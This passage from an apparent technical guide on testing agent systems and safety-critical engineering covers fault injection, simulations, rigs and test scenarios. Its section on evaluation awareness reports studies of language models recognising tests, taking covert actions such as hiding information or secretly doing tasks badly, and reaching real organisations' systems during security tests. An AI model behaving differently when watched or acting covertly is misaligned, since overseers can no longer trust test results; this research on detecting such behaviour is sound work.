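In the sequential arrangement, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. In the hierarchical arrangement, a supervisor delegates to the worker and checks what the worker returns. The flat arrangement is the same as the sequential one, except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent.

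The main experiment used six types of fault. One stopped the request from reaching the worker, and the other five affected the evidence the worker passed on. The injector deleted the evidence, delayed it past its deadline, replaced it with an old message, corrupted it, or removed required fields while leaving the message valid. Of 16,200 scheduled faults, 15,882 occurred, and the researchers left the other 318 out of the analysis. Of the faults that occurred, 80.2% led to a failed task.

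About two thirds of those failures, 8,335, had complete records of whether anything in the system had reacted. Of these, 20.7% were silent, and that share varied greatly with the type of fault.

| Injected fault | Share of recorded failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence with required fields missing | 76.2% |
| Corrupted evidence | 26.3% |
| Old message in place of the new one | 10.0% |
| Request to the worker lost | 2.3% |
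| Evidence lost | 0% |
| Evidence past its deadline | 0% |

When a message is missing, the receiver has nothing to work on, so the run stops or times out. An incomplete message can go unnoticed because it still looks like a message. In one run on a discussion website, three evidence fields were missing, and the verifier accepted the rest without flagging the gap.

The arrangements differed even more. Under faults, the flat arrangement completed 53.0% of tasks, the sequential one 3.3% and the hierarchical one 3.2%. Most of this gap comes from where the faults were injected, so it doesn't show that flat teams of agents are generally some sixteen times as robust. The flat arrangement's extra connection carries a copy of the evidence from before the injector touches it. Five of the six main faults hit the other route, so an intact copy usually reached the deciding agent. When the evidence was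 lost, the flat arrangement succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than the sequential one.

Comparisons at earlier stages confirm this explanation. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the request to the worker, or the tool result returned to the worker, the arrangements differed by less than a point, because the routes had not yet split and both depended on the missing message. If most of the faults in the main experiment had been at these stages, the three arrangements would have had nearly equal results.

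Reading the source again can make up for lost data, just as a second route can. In the website administration tasks, the worker reads tables in a loop. Among 110 comparable sequential and hierarchical runs with one model in which a table was lost, 82 received another table later, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 received no later table, and all of them failed.

The success rates also depend on a strict definition of success, which for some tasks required the expected evidence to reach the end of the chain. The run with the three missing fields counted as a failure even though it gave the right answer, so the 3% figures do not mean that 97% of the answers were wrong. The strict definition is probably right for a payment system, because an agent should not pay even the correct sum without having seen the approval.

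The payment agent could receive the original invoice along with the record, which would give the invoice system a second route. A record that lost its currency on the way would then do less harm. Sending the record twice would not help if the reader agent had misread the invoice. The researchers found the same limit when they added a check that rejected incomplete or inconsistent evidence and fetched it again. When only the first handoff was corrupted, all 18 sequential runs succeeded. When the replacement was corrupted too, none did, and when every route was corrupted, all 18 runs of the flat arrangement also failed.

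The second route reduced total failures much more than silent ones. In the runs with complete records, the sequential arrangement failed 94.6% of the time and the flat one 32.1%, but silent failures occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones. Silent failures therefore rose from under a fifth of all failures to about half. A company that adds a second route will see far fewer errors, but that doesn't mean the dangerous ones have gone.

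### Broken tools

Like messages, tools can fail. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP tools. To estimate how often each kind of fault occurs, they had a language model sort 57,240 public discussions of problems and changes in 1,774 MCP projects, and two researchers checked a sample. The injector then drew faults in the proportions found. About 71% of the faults were plain error messages and 91% were permanent. They acknowledge that people seldom report glitches that go away, so the mix is useful for stress testing but doesn't predict how often each fault will occur in practice.

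The experiment had 1,350 runs, covering 25 tasks, three repetitions, three agent frameworks, two sizes of one open-weight model, and three conditions: no injector, an injector that changed nothing, and an injector with faults. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. Of the 450 runs with faults scheduled, 55 received none, 29 of them because the agent never called a tool. Excluding these 55 runs increases the drop from 60% to 67%, so failing to confirm that faults occurred can make agents look more robust than they are.

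The score of 3.23 is hard to interpret. Once drawn, a permanent fault applied to every tool, so in roughly two thirds of the draws every later call returned an error until the run ended, and no agent can honestly complete a map search without a map. The judge, itself a language model, gave zero on every measure to an agent that reported it could not query the map tool and offered to try another way. It gave 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task to an agent that never called its unit converter and did the sums from memory. The score is therefore high for some answers that a careful company would reject and low for some agents that correctly detected a fault. It is more useful to know that over 90% of the faulted runs completed, most with clearly worse answers, because a company that counted only completed jobs would have noticed little.

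The larger model, with 120 billion parameters against 20 billion, was no more tolerant of faults. It completed 91.1% of its runs with injected faults and the smaller one 95.6%, but about half of that gap was also present without faults, and the rest could be chance. The two models kept almost the same share of their normal scores, though the interval is wide enough that either could have a moderate advantage. We therefore found no evidence that size helps, but we tested only two models from one family. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that changing the model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of failures, while changing to the flat arrangement rescued 19.3% to 27.0%.

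Models did differ, however, in *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), which replayed recorded tool replies to five agents and changed one reply per run. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the worst passed 77. In one scenario, the agent had to give India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure with the year in a separate field. Three agents reported the old figure as current, and two noticed the year. The results probably differ because a better model can use a clue that is still in the message, but no model can use evidence it never received.

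All five agents did worst when replies were stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty, and the best agent passed 29 of 40 such scenarios. Mazumder and Lia wrote these scenarios themselves, so the exact pass rates are of little use outside their suite. Retrying failed calls raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts and errors from as low as three out of ten to ten out of ten, but it did not help with stale data, because a retry returns the same old figure.

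*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected timeouts, rate limits, cut-off replies and changed formats into tools for scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping. A simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), while one that also reflects on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). The gap is about 1.6 standard errors, so it is weak evidence that simpler agents recover better. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

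AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), changes the replies that agents get from the model provider. Its project page lists 65 fault configurations, tested on five agent systems with four models. The share of tasks solved fell by up to 50 percentage points. Truncated and empty replies did more harm than more severe faults because they spread undetected, and attempts to diagnose truncation were right only 4.3% of the time. Tan, Sun and colleagues also report that the systems had the same robustness ranking whichever model they used, although a persistent fault could wipe out the advantage of a better design.

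*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) includes message faults in a wider list of agent-system faults. It starts from the observation that agents coordinate in free-form language. Engineers therefore can't rely on a fixed message format to catch errors in the agents' messages.

Delay should be tested separately. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues delayed one message by a second. The run took about 1.3 seconds longer in a two-agent demonstration and 59 seconds longer on average in ChatDev, a larger system in which agents design, write and test software. The median increase in ChatDev was only 6.6 seconds, so a few runs account for most of the average, and some of the excess may be ordinary variation between runs.

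### When a failed test is evidence against the agent

If a tester makes a tool falsely report success and the agent passes the report on, whether the agent did anything wrong depends on what it could have known. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined this with simulated customer-service jobs for an airline and a shop. In one fault, the agent asks the airline's tool to change a reservation, and the tool reports the change without making it. The agent can discover this by looking the reservation up again.

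The main analysis covers 141 runs of this fault with five models. In 101 of them, the agent acted on the false report or repeated it to the customer. In 17 of those 101, it had already seen the unchanged reservation. In 27 it checked the reservation only after it had told the customer, and in 57 it never checked.

The 101 runs are good evidence that a false confirmation spreads through these agents. Only 17 of them can show whether the agents ignored contradicting evidence, because in the other 84 the agent didn't look at that evidence in time. One model adopted the error in every run without ever seeing the evidence first, so its 100% failure rate shows that it didn't check, but not how it weighs evidence. Whether failing to check is a fault depends on the specification. If a payment agent's specification says "confirm every transfer on the statement", all 84 runs without a timely check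 are failures.

When the researchers removed a cue in the interface to read the reservation back, the error spread in all 115 runs instead of 76. The test therefore measures the agent together with its tools and instructions, so a company can't assume the error will spread at the same rate if it uses the same model in another system.

He and colleagues accept a fault for their benchmark only after finding a permitted sequence of steps that could have shown the agent valid evidence before it used the false value. The evidence must come from a source with at least as much authority as the false report, concern the same item and request, be unaffected by the injected change, and be enough to contradict the report given what the agent knows. These conditions would also distinguish between the earlier results. If every tool returns an error, the agent has ample evidence that something is wrong.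 If the tester changes a merchant's account number in the only place it is stored, the payment agent has no such evidence, so a failure there points to a problem with the design.

Agents can also act on wrong data when the evidence against it is in view. In another fault from the same study, the tool moved a customer's return flight to an earlier date that conflicted with the outbound flight listed in the same reply. The agents used the wrong date in all 149 runs of the main analysis.

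### From lost messages to wrong meanings

The procedure carries over to agents with little change. An injector works on a handoff as it does on a radar cable, and the control run, the check on arrival and the arithmetic are the same. Loss, delay and duplication are also the faults that ordinary software can repair. In a smaller experiment by Zhou and colleagues, resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% on those faults. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends such experiments at least monthly, with written criteria for acceptable behaviour in each scenario.

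A wrong meaning is much harder to inject than a lost message. A tester can delete a message without reading it, whether it carries radar data or an invoice. To give it a wrong meaning, the tester has to know the right one and choose among countless wrong ones. Ballista's lists for each data type help little, because 8000 and 800000 are both valid amounts. MCP-Injector simulates a wrong answer by replacing about a third of the words in a reply with random values of the same type, which are probably easier to notice than a plausible sum in the wrong unit. *The Fault You Never Inject* (2026), an essay on the personal blog tianpan.co, claims that almost nobody tests for tools that answer promptly, in the right format, with a wrong value. AgentCheck and SSCBench now do, but each relies on a small set of cases that people built and checked.

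The right meaning may not be written down anywhere. *FLARE* (2026), on automatic testing of agent systems, points out that an agent's definition is usually scattered over prompts, descriptions, code comments and configuration files, so a tester can't easily extract a machine-readable specification. Judging the outcome requires the same missing knowledge, and automatic judges don't remove the difficulty. When He and colleagues used several automatic methods to look for the step at which an agent first relied on a false value, the best method found the exact step in 51% of cases.

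For the invoice system, the tester can start with the assumptions the company has already written down. The tester violates each assumption the payment agent relies on, while keeping the record valid in every other respect.

| Assumption | Injected fault | Result if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Each record number represents a separate debt | A paid record arrives again under a new number | The merchant gets the money twice |
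| The amount is in cents | The record for $8,000 contains 8000 | The merchant gets $80 |
| The account belongs to the merchant | The record contains another supplier's account | The wrong company gets the money |
| The approval still stands | The approver withdraws its approval, and the injector holds back the message | The company pays a bill it has refused |

As in SSCBench, each of these faults also needs a check on whether the payment agent can see anything that would contradict the false value. The agent could see the second account number in the company's list of suppliers, if it has access to that list. A paid record under a new number looks like a new debt unless the record also carries the merchant's own invoice number. Without that field, the payment agent would fail all 200 such tests with any model, which would show that the company needs to change the record.

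## Test rigs and simulations, and when to believe them

A tester who injects a fault into the payment agent's records can't let the agent send real money, and a tester who cuts a car's radar signal can't do it in traffic. The first replaces the bank with a simulation, a program that imitates how something real behaves, and the second does the same with the road. Their results depend on how good the imitation is.

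### From pure simulation to the real vehicle

Engineers usually replace simulated parts with real ones in steps. For the car that brakes by itself, the steps would be these.

| Step | What is real | What it can newly reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Nothing | A flawed design, such as a rule that brakes too late at high speed |
| Software-in-the-loop | The controller's code, on an ordinary computer | Programming errors, such as a wrong unit |
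| Hardware-in-the-loop | The controller itself, with its code and connectors | Missed deadlines, electrical faults, misread messages |
| Test track | The whole car, with a dummy as the pedestrian | Errors in the simulated radar, brakes and tyres |
| Public road | Everything | Situations that nobody thought to stage |

Each step takes longer per scenario. A pure simulation can run faster than the events it imitates, and engineers can copy it onto as many computers as they can afford. A real controller runs in real time, so one rig needs about 56 hours to run 10,000 scenarios of 20 seconds each. A track team that stages a scenario every ten minutes would need more than 200 working days to stage them all. Teams therefore run many scenarios on the faster steps and use the results to choose a few for the slower ones.

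The more expensive tests also check the cheaper ones. If a car stops two metres later on the track than it did on the rig, something in the rig's model of the car is wrong, and engineers need to recheck every earlier result that depended on it.

### Inside a hardware-in-the-loop rig

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects a real controller to a real-time simulation of everything around it. For the braking car, the rig is a cabinet containing the controller, a simulator that calculates the car's motion, and interface cards that convert the simulator's numbers into electrical signals and back.

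1. The simulator starts the car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with an obstacle 40 metres ahead. It recalculates speed and distance every millisecond.
2. Every 50 milliseconds it writes the distance and closing speed into a message in the radar's format and sends it down the kind of cable the radar would use.
3. A real wheel sensor gives a pulse whenever a tooth on a metal ring passes it. If the ring has 48 teeth and the wheel is two metres around, the wheel turns ten times a second, so an interface card generates 480 pulses a second.
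4. Another card sets the voltages that tell the controller the driver is not touching the pedals.
5. At 28 metres the controller decides to brake and sends a current to the brake valve. The rig has an electrical load in the valve's place and measures the current.
6. The simulator converts the current into braking force and slows the car. The next radar message and the next wheel pulses reflect the lower speed.

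The last step closes the loop, because the controller's decision changes what it receives next. A recording of real radar data can't close the loop, because the recorded car moves the same way whatever the controller decides.

The simulator also has to run in real time. If it takes 1.3 milliseconds to calculate each millisecond of motion, the simulated car moves in slow motion and the controller seems to react faster than it would on the road.

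Suppose the simulated brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second each second. From 20 metres per second, the car stops in 25 metres, three metres short of an obstacle 28 metres away. But real brakes take time to build up pressure. If that takes 0.2 seconds, the car travels another four metres at full speed and hits the obstacle at 4 metres per second. The controller, its code and its wiring were all real, but the prediction was wrong because the simulated brakes worked instantly. Starliner's emulator, which lacked the valve map, had the same kind of gap. In the Ariane 5 tests, engineers simulated the guidance unit that later failed. The section on changes discusses that case.

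### Linking warships from land

The US Navy used hardware-in-the-loop testing for a whole group of ships. In the 1990s, ships in one battle group ran different combat systems, which the Navy had introduced and upgraded at different times. These used different programs to identify and track aircraft, and operators relied on workarounds such as shouted warnings, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2001). Route Fifty's *Bringing high tech to the seas proves a tough challenge* (1998) reports that two cruisers had to miss a deployment with their battle group because a new network linking ships' systems did not work properly with the software already aboard.

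In August 1998 the head of the Navy ordered that every battle group have its combat systems certified as interoperable before it deployed. Engineers had usually found interoperability problems only when they joined the systems on a ship or at a single test centre. The Navy's laboratories already owned most of the equipment, so instead of moving it they connected their sites over leased telephone-company lines to form the Distributed Engineering Plant. The first trial, for the battle group of the carrier John F. Kennedy, took six weeks in early 1999 and used eight sites from Virginia to California (U.S. Naval Institute, 1999).

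*The Navy Distributed Engineering Plant (DEP) Bottom Up Review* (Foster, Flory and colleagues, 2009) describes how a DEP test works. Each site runs one or more real combat systems, the computers and software that a ship would carry. A control centre at Dahlgren in Virginia sends every site the same scripted air attack at the same moment, as simulated radar input. The systems exchange what they detect over simulated Navy data links. Operators intervene as little as possible, so the test measures the systems and not the crew's workarounds. Analysts then compare the recordings to check whether every ship had the same picture of the aircraft around it.

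The Navy ran its first formal test in June 1999 and had tested nine more battle groups by 2001. The tests found mismatches in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from hostile ones, in the data links and their controllers, and in calculations that worked only with certain versions of a system. The Navy could also connect unfinished software, so developers learned of mismatches while they were still cheap to fix.

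The sites were on land, so the radio conditions were simulated too. At sea, layers of air can bend radio signals or make them fade. The land tests left this out, so engineers could rule out bad reception when looking for the cause of a mismatch. But a clean result did not show that the ships would cope with bad reception. After the Kennedy trial, operators said the picture was the clearest they had ever seen in a test environment. That may have been partly because the simulated links were cleaner than real ones. The engineers had checked the simulated links before the first trial, and the project's technical coordinator called their accuracy a critical requirement.

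No one was obliged to fix the problems the tests revealed, either. Interoperability had generally not been a specific requirement for the programmes that bought the combat systems. Maier describes this difficulty in systems whose parts have separate managers. The test programme lost its funding in the Navy's plan for 2002 and recovered only enough for air defence tests. Years later, Foster and colleagues found that the committee that certified ships gave the test team its objectives without the requirements behind them, and some of the resulting analysis did not answer the committee's questions.

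### The simulation that delayed the F-35's test report

Testers wanted to fly the F-35 fighter against dense, modern air defences, but the military's outdoor ranges do not have the latest of these. Smith (2018) says in *Joint Simulation Environment*, a Navy presentation, that testers could not carry out a significant share of the planned test points on open-air ranges. The programme therefore built the Joint Simulation Environment in Maryland, where pilots in linked simulators fly a digital model of the F-35 against simulated defences.

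DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, described the F-35 simulation's delays in its yearly reports, beginning with *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for 2021. A government team took over the simulation work from the aircraft's maker, Lockheed Martin, in 2015 and expected to finish in 2017, but the date slipped by nearly a year every year for six years. The team had underestimated the work of joining the models and validating them against data from real F-35 flights. By June 2021 the testers had finished their outdoor trials. DOT&E reported in 2022 that the remaining 64 trials, 42% of the mission trials the plan required, were all in the simulation.

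The trials needed simulation because they covered missions that the ranges could not support. This also made the simulation hard to validate, because the flight data came from missions that the ranges could support. Engineers could check each model separately and then check that the models interacted correctly, but they had no real flights to compare with the densest scenarios. In October 2022 the officials who had to approve the simulation rated 74% of the validation files for single components as likely to pass, while the check on how the models worked together was still under way.

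Late that year the military testers proposed a different arrangement, in which they joined the validation team and took over management of the simulation project. According to AFOTEC, the US Air Force's operational test centre, this sped up the work. A committee accredited the simulation (formally accepted it for this use) on 1 September 2023, and the pilots flew the last of the 64 missions on 21 September. This account comes from one of the organisations involved and the test report is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the new arrangement worked better or the committee accepted more uncertainty about the simulation.

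DOT&E published that report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March. DOT&E notes that by then the factory had been building F-35s for nearly thirteen years. It had produced 540 for the US services by September 2022, before any of the 64 trials. Because validation was slow, the Pentagon bought aircraft for years without the evidence about the most dangerous missions.

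The approval covered one version of the aircraft. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, from its report for 2025, says that the simulator's model of newer F-35 software was due for initial delivery, with limited checks, around the end of that year. The team planned to finish validating it for test purposes in fiscal year 2027.

### How NASA grades a simulation

NASA wrote a standard for judging simulations after it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of foam had struck the shuttle's wing during launch, and engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage while the crew was in orbit. They had calibrated Crater on pieces hundreds of times smaller. It predicted deep damage, but they discounted the result because Crater usually overestimated, even though they had no way of knowing whether it did so for a piece that large.

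NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), the current edition of NASA-STD-7009, grades a simulation from 0 to 4 on each of eleven factors. Five concern its development and six concern a particular set of its results. NASA (2026) has since published a handbook on applying the standard. The table applies five of the factors to the braking rig, which its engineers have compared with track runs on dry asphalt.

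| Factor | What it asks | Requirement for grade 4 | Braking rig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did the programmers build the simulation they specified? | Reliable checks of the whole model, with all errors within the requirements | With instant brakes, the simulator gives the 25-metre stop that an engineer works out by hand |
| Validation | Does it match the real system for its intended use? | All outputs match measurements of the real system, in its real environment and over its full range | It matches on dry asphalt, and nobody has compared it on wet roads |
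| Input pedigree | Where do the input data come from? | All inputs are traceable to the real system and accurate enough | The tyre data come from a catalogue |
| Uncertainty | How far could the result be off? | A statistical analysis that includes all known sources of uncertainty | Engineers run brake delays from 0.15 to 0.25 seconds |
| Use assessment (formerly use history) | Have people used it successfully for this before? | The use is inside the validated range and nearly identical to earlier ones | Suitable for the same car, but not for a lorry |

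Verification and validation are easy to confuse. The first simulator, with its instant brakes, would pass verification if its specification said that brakes work instantly, but it would fail validation when its results were compared with the first track run.

The uncertainty row can change a conclusion. With a delay of 0.15 seconds, the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle, but with 0.25 seconds it hits the obstacle at 5.7 metres per second. A single run at 0.2 seconds would give one impact speed and would not show this range.

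NASA gives no partial credit within a factor, and it encourages each project to set a minimum grade for every factor. These minimums are more useful than an average, because a rig with perfect code that has never been compared with a real car could have a respectable average and still give badly wrong results.

### When 90% agreement is not enough

Engineers often summarise a comparison between a simulation and reality with one figure, the share of cases in which the two agree. Suppose they run 100 scenarios both on the rig and on the track, and the car fails to stop in 20 of them on the track.

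| | Car fails on the track | Car passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Rig predicts failure | 12 | 2 |
| Rig predicts a pass | 8 | 78 |

The rig and the track gave the same result in 90 of the 100 scenarios (12 + 78), but the rig missed 8 of the 20 real failures, or 40%. Predicting a pass every time, with no simulation, would give 80% agreement.

Agreement looks even better when failures are rare. Suppose the rig still misses 40% of failures and gives 2.5% false alarms, but only 2% of scenarios are real failures. Among 1,000 scenarios, it predicts 12 of the 20 failures and raises about 25 false alarms. Agreement rises to nearly 97%, though the rig is no better than before. A rig that always predicts a pass reaches 98%.

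The engineers should therefore report the share of real failures that the rig predicts. With only 20 failures, Wilson's formula (from the section on fault injection) gives a wide range for this share, from about 39% to 78%. They need more failures to narrow it, so they should add difficult scenarios instead of more easy ones.

The engineers also have to track-test scenarios that the rig predicts the car will pass. If they repeated only the 14 predicted failures to save track time, they would confirm 12 of them, conclude that the rig is slightly too pessimistic, and miss the eight failures among the predicted passes.

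The rig's usefulness depends partly on what the missed failures have in common. If all eight happened on wet roads, the rig predicted every failure on dry ones, so the engineers can rely on it for dry roads and test wet scenarios on the track until somebody corrects the tyre model. If the eight have nothing in common, the engineers can't tell which of the rig's results to trust, and it is much less useful.

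### Sandboxes and mocked tools

Developers of agent systems work through similar steps. They can start with the mocked model responses covered in an earlier section, which leave out the live model. Next, they run live agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment where the agents' actions have no outside effect. There, the payment agent calls a mocked bank tool, a program that accepts a transfer order and returns a plausible reply. The company can then connect the agents to the bank's own test service, later let them process real invoices while a person makes the payments, and finally let them make small payments themselves. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends stages of this kind, in which possible harm grows gradually and each stage adds a different sort of evidence.

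Like the simulated brakes, a mocked tool tends to be simpler than the real one. A mocked bank might answer every order at once with "completed". A real bank may answer "accepted", then reject the transfer at settlement the next working day because the merchant has closed the account. If the payment agent treats "accepted" as paid, every sandbox run would pass, but with the real bank the merchant would get nothing and the records would show no problem.

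On NASA's scale, many sandboxes would do well on verification, because programmers test their mocks, but probably badly on validation, because few teams send the same order to the mock and to the bank's test service and compare the replies. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* sets a similar requirement for agents, under which evidence supports a claim about the system in service only as far as the thing tested, the conditions, the sampled cases and the measures match those in service. The company can build the mock bank from recorded replies, including rejections and delays, as with the mock reader agent.

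### Simulated users

Many agents work with people, and testers often use a language model to play the person. They give it a goal and some background, such as "you want to return a jacket and have lost the receipt", and let it converse with the agent. This is fast and cheap, but testers need to validate that the simulated user behaves like a real customer. Researchers have begun to study this by giving the same tasks to people.

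Two studies from 2026 compared simulated customers with real people using τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks for an online shop and an airline. *Lost in Simulation* used the shop tasks and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The same agent's measured success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with the human results, simulated customers made the agent look worse on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation predicted its results with them less accurately.

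*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* ran all 165 tasks with 451 people as customers and compared them with 31 models in the same role. The simulated customers were too cooperative, too alike, and rarely frustrated or unclear, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated customers also rated the service more favourably.

The two studies agree that simulated users distort the result, but they disagree on the direction for hard tasks. A company therefore can't correct its figures by subtracting a fixed amount. Both cover short customer-service jobs with paid participants, who may be more patient than real customers, so the gap between simulated users and real customers could be larger than the studies measured.

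For the invoice system, a simulated merchant who is asked about a reminder might reply, "This refers to invoice 4471 of 3 March." A real one might write "as discussed, see attached" and forget the attachment. The company can check its old correspondence with merchants to see how often real replies lack the information the agents need, and make the simulated merchant leave it out at the same rate.

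### When a model recognises the test

A brake controller behaves the same on a rig as in a car if it receives the same signals. The nearest exception I know of is Volkswagen's diesel cars. Engineers deliberately gave them software that used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to detect an official emissions test, and that cleaned the exhaust fully only during the test. Even if nobody designed it to, a language model can infer from its input text that it is probably being tested, and it may then behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

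Language models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 records of model conversations and tasks and asked models which came from tests and which from real use. The score was the chance of rating a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.83 and a human comparison group 0.92.

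In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI measured whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. They had trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user or secretly doing a task badly. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the other. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this recognition and more common when they weakened it. The researchers concluded that recognition could account for part of the improvement, but they could not say how much.

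Later reports support this. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in about 13% of the conversations in one automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that recognition, some kinds of bad behaviour increased. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and found so much evaluation awareness that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. These findings are for older models, so they don't show how often current models recognise a test.

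Suppose the approver agent refuses 99% of false invoices when it recognises a test and 90% when it does not. If it recognises 60% of the test cases as tests, its measured refusal rate is 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 90% = 95.4%. In service, where it seldom suspects a test, the rate would be close to 90%. The company would expect fewer than 5 false invoices in 100 to get through, but about 10 would.

The company can look for such an effect with the interference test from the section on partitions. It sends the approver the same false invoice many times, sometimes with signs of a test and sometimes without. The signs might be a bank called "TestBank", invoices numbered 1 to 50, or a supplier list with only three names. If the refusal rates differ, the signs affect the approver's decisions, and the company should remove them from its other tests. Equal rates rule out only the signs that the tester tried.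 Other signs may still affect the approver, and its written reasoning may not mention them. Old invoices with their original layouts and mistakes make good test cases because they weren't invented for a test.

Reid and colleagues' 2025 report concentrates on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones, which is probably the right priority for most invoice systems. But an agent can behave differently in tests without intending to deceive. If its training included many exercises with false invoices, it may check more carefully when a task resembles those exercises.

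### Keeping the test away from real systems

Using more real parts can make a test more realistic and so harder for an agent to recognise, but it also makes isolation more important. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had got into real organisations' systems during security tests because the test set-ups were wrongly connected to the outside world. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* treats that month's disclosures by AI developers as symptoms of test practice that is still largely improvised. Evaluation awareness can make such isolation failures worse, since an agent that mistakes a real system for part of a test may do things there that it would otherwise refuse to do.

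A brake rig isn't connected to any car on the motorway, but a sandbox usually runs on computers that could reach the live bank. Its isolation therefore depends on settings, which testers have to check. Before any agent starts, the tester can send a request from inside the sandbox to the live bank's address and confirm that it fails. The company should also give the sandbox a login that only the bank's test service accepts, so that the live bank will still refuse payments from the sandbox if somebody later changes the network settings by mistake.

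## Choosing scenarios and pass marks for acceptance

The company now has a safe place to run its agents, but before it lets them handle real money, it has to choose which cases to run and how many successes are enough. A scenario describes how a situation develops over time, and it becomes a test case only when somebody adds pass and fail criteria. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes this definition from an early edition of ISO 21448, a car safety standard.

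### Following one mission through every system

Armed forces start from a mission thread, which is the complete sequence of activities that accomplishes one mission, together with the systems and people that carry them out. In an air-defence network, one thread begins when a radar detects a missile and ends when a battery launches an interceptor. The launch might have to come within 100 seconds of detection.

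| Step | Who does it | Time allowed by its own specification |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the detection | Radar | 10 seconds |
| Identify the object | Command centre | 30 seconds |
| Authorise the launch | Commander | 20 seconds |
| Launch | Missile battery | 15 seconds |

The steps add up to 75 seconds, so the thread has 25 seconds to spare. If an ally's aircraft are flying in the same area, the command centre also has to ask the ally whether the object is one of theirs, and the ally's rules allow 40 seconds for a reply. The launch can then come after 115 seconds, even though every system has stayed within its limit.

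Tests of the separate interfaces would all pass. Testers find the delay only if they time the thread from first input to final effect and include an ally. Where the systems have independent owners, the 100-second figure may not appear in any contract, so the thread also shows who has to agree to a shorter limit. Threads can also compete. Two missiles from different directions start two threads that need the same commander, so testers have to run some threads at the same time.

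### From a sentence to a single run

Road traffic has few fixed procedures, so car engineers need another way to organise their test cases. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposes three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, so that experts can discuss it. A logical scenario describes it with measurable quantities, each with a range. A concrete scenario gives each quantity a single value, so that a rig or a track team can run it. Here is one situation at all three levels, with invented numbers.

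| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a straight motorway, a slower car moves from the next lane into the gap ahead of the automated car |
| Logical | Automated car at 60–130 km/h; other car 10–50 km/h slower; gap of 5–60 m; sideways speed of 0.5–2 m/s |
| Concrete | Automated car at 100 km/h; other car 30 km/h slower; gap of 25 m; sideways speed of 1 m/s |

Four quantities with ten values each give 10,000 concrete scenarios, which one hardware-in-the-loop rig can run in a little over two days. Adding road curvature, road wetness, lighting and a third vehicle, also with ten values each, raises the total to 100 million, which would take the same rig about 63 years.

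Engineers therefore pick representative values. They can divide a range into groups of values that the car should handle alike and test one from each, test values on either side of a limit, or choose combinations so that every pair of values occurs at least once. Menzel and colleagues recommend such methods but acknowledge that these methods do not show how much testing is enough.

A logical scenario can also state how often each value occurs in real traffic, which matters when engineers turn test results into a failure rate. Suppose the car fails in every cut-in with a gap under 10 metres and in no others. If the engineers spread their runs evenly from 5 to 60 metres, the car will fail about 9% of them. But if only one real cut-in in 1,000 has a gap under 10 metres, the car will fail in 0.1% of cut-ins in service.

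The method can't generate a situation that nobody has described. Uber's designers had not accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks, so no choice of parameter ranges would have produced Elaine Herzberg's movements. Menzel and colleagues think it is impossible to write a complete set of requirements for highly automated vehicles.

### What the driving rules ask for

ISO 21448 deals with cars that cause harm even though nothing in them has broken, like the car that braked for a steel sign. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

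ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) gives guidance on using scenarios to evaluate automated cars during development. It applies to motorways and similar limited-access roads, and it excludes misuse, the driver interface and cybersecurity. A company that followed it would therefore need other guidance to address risks like the distracted operator in Tempe.

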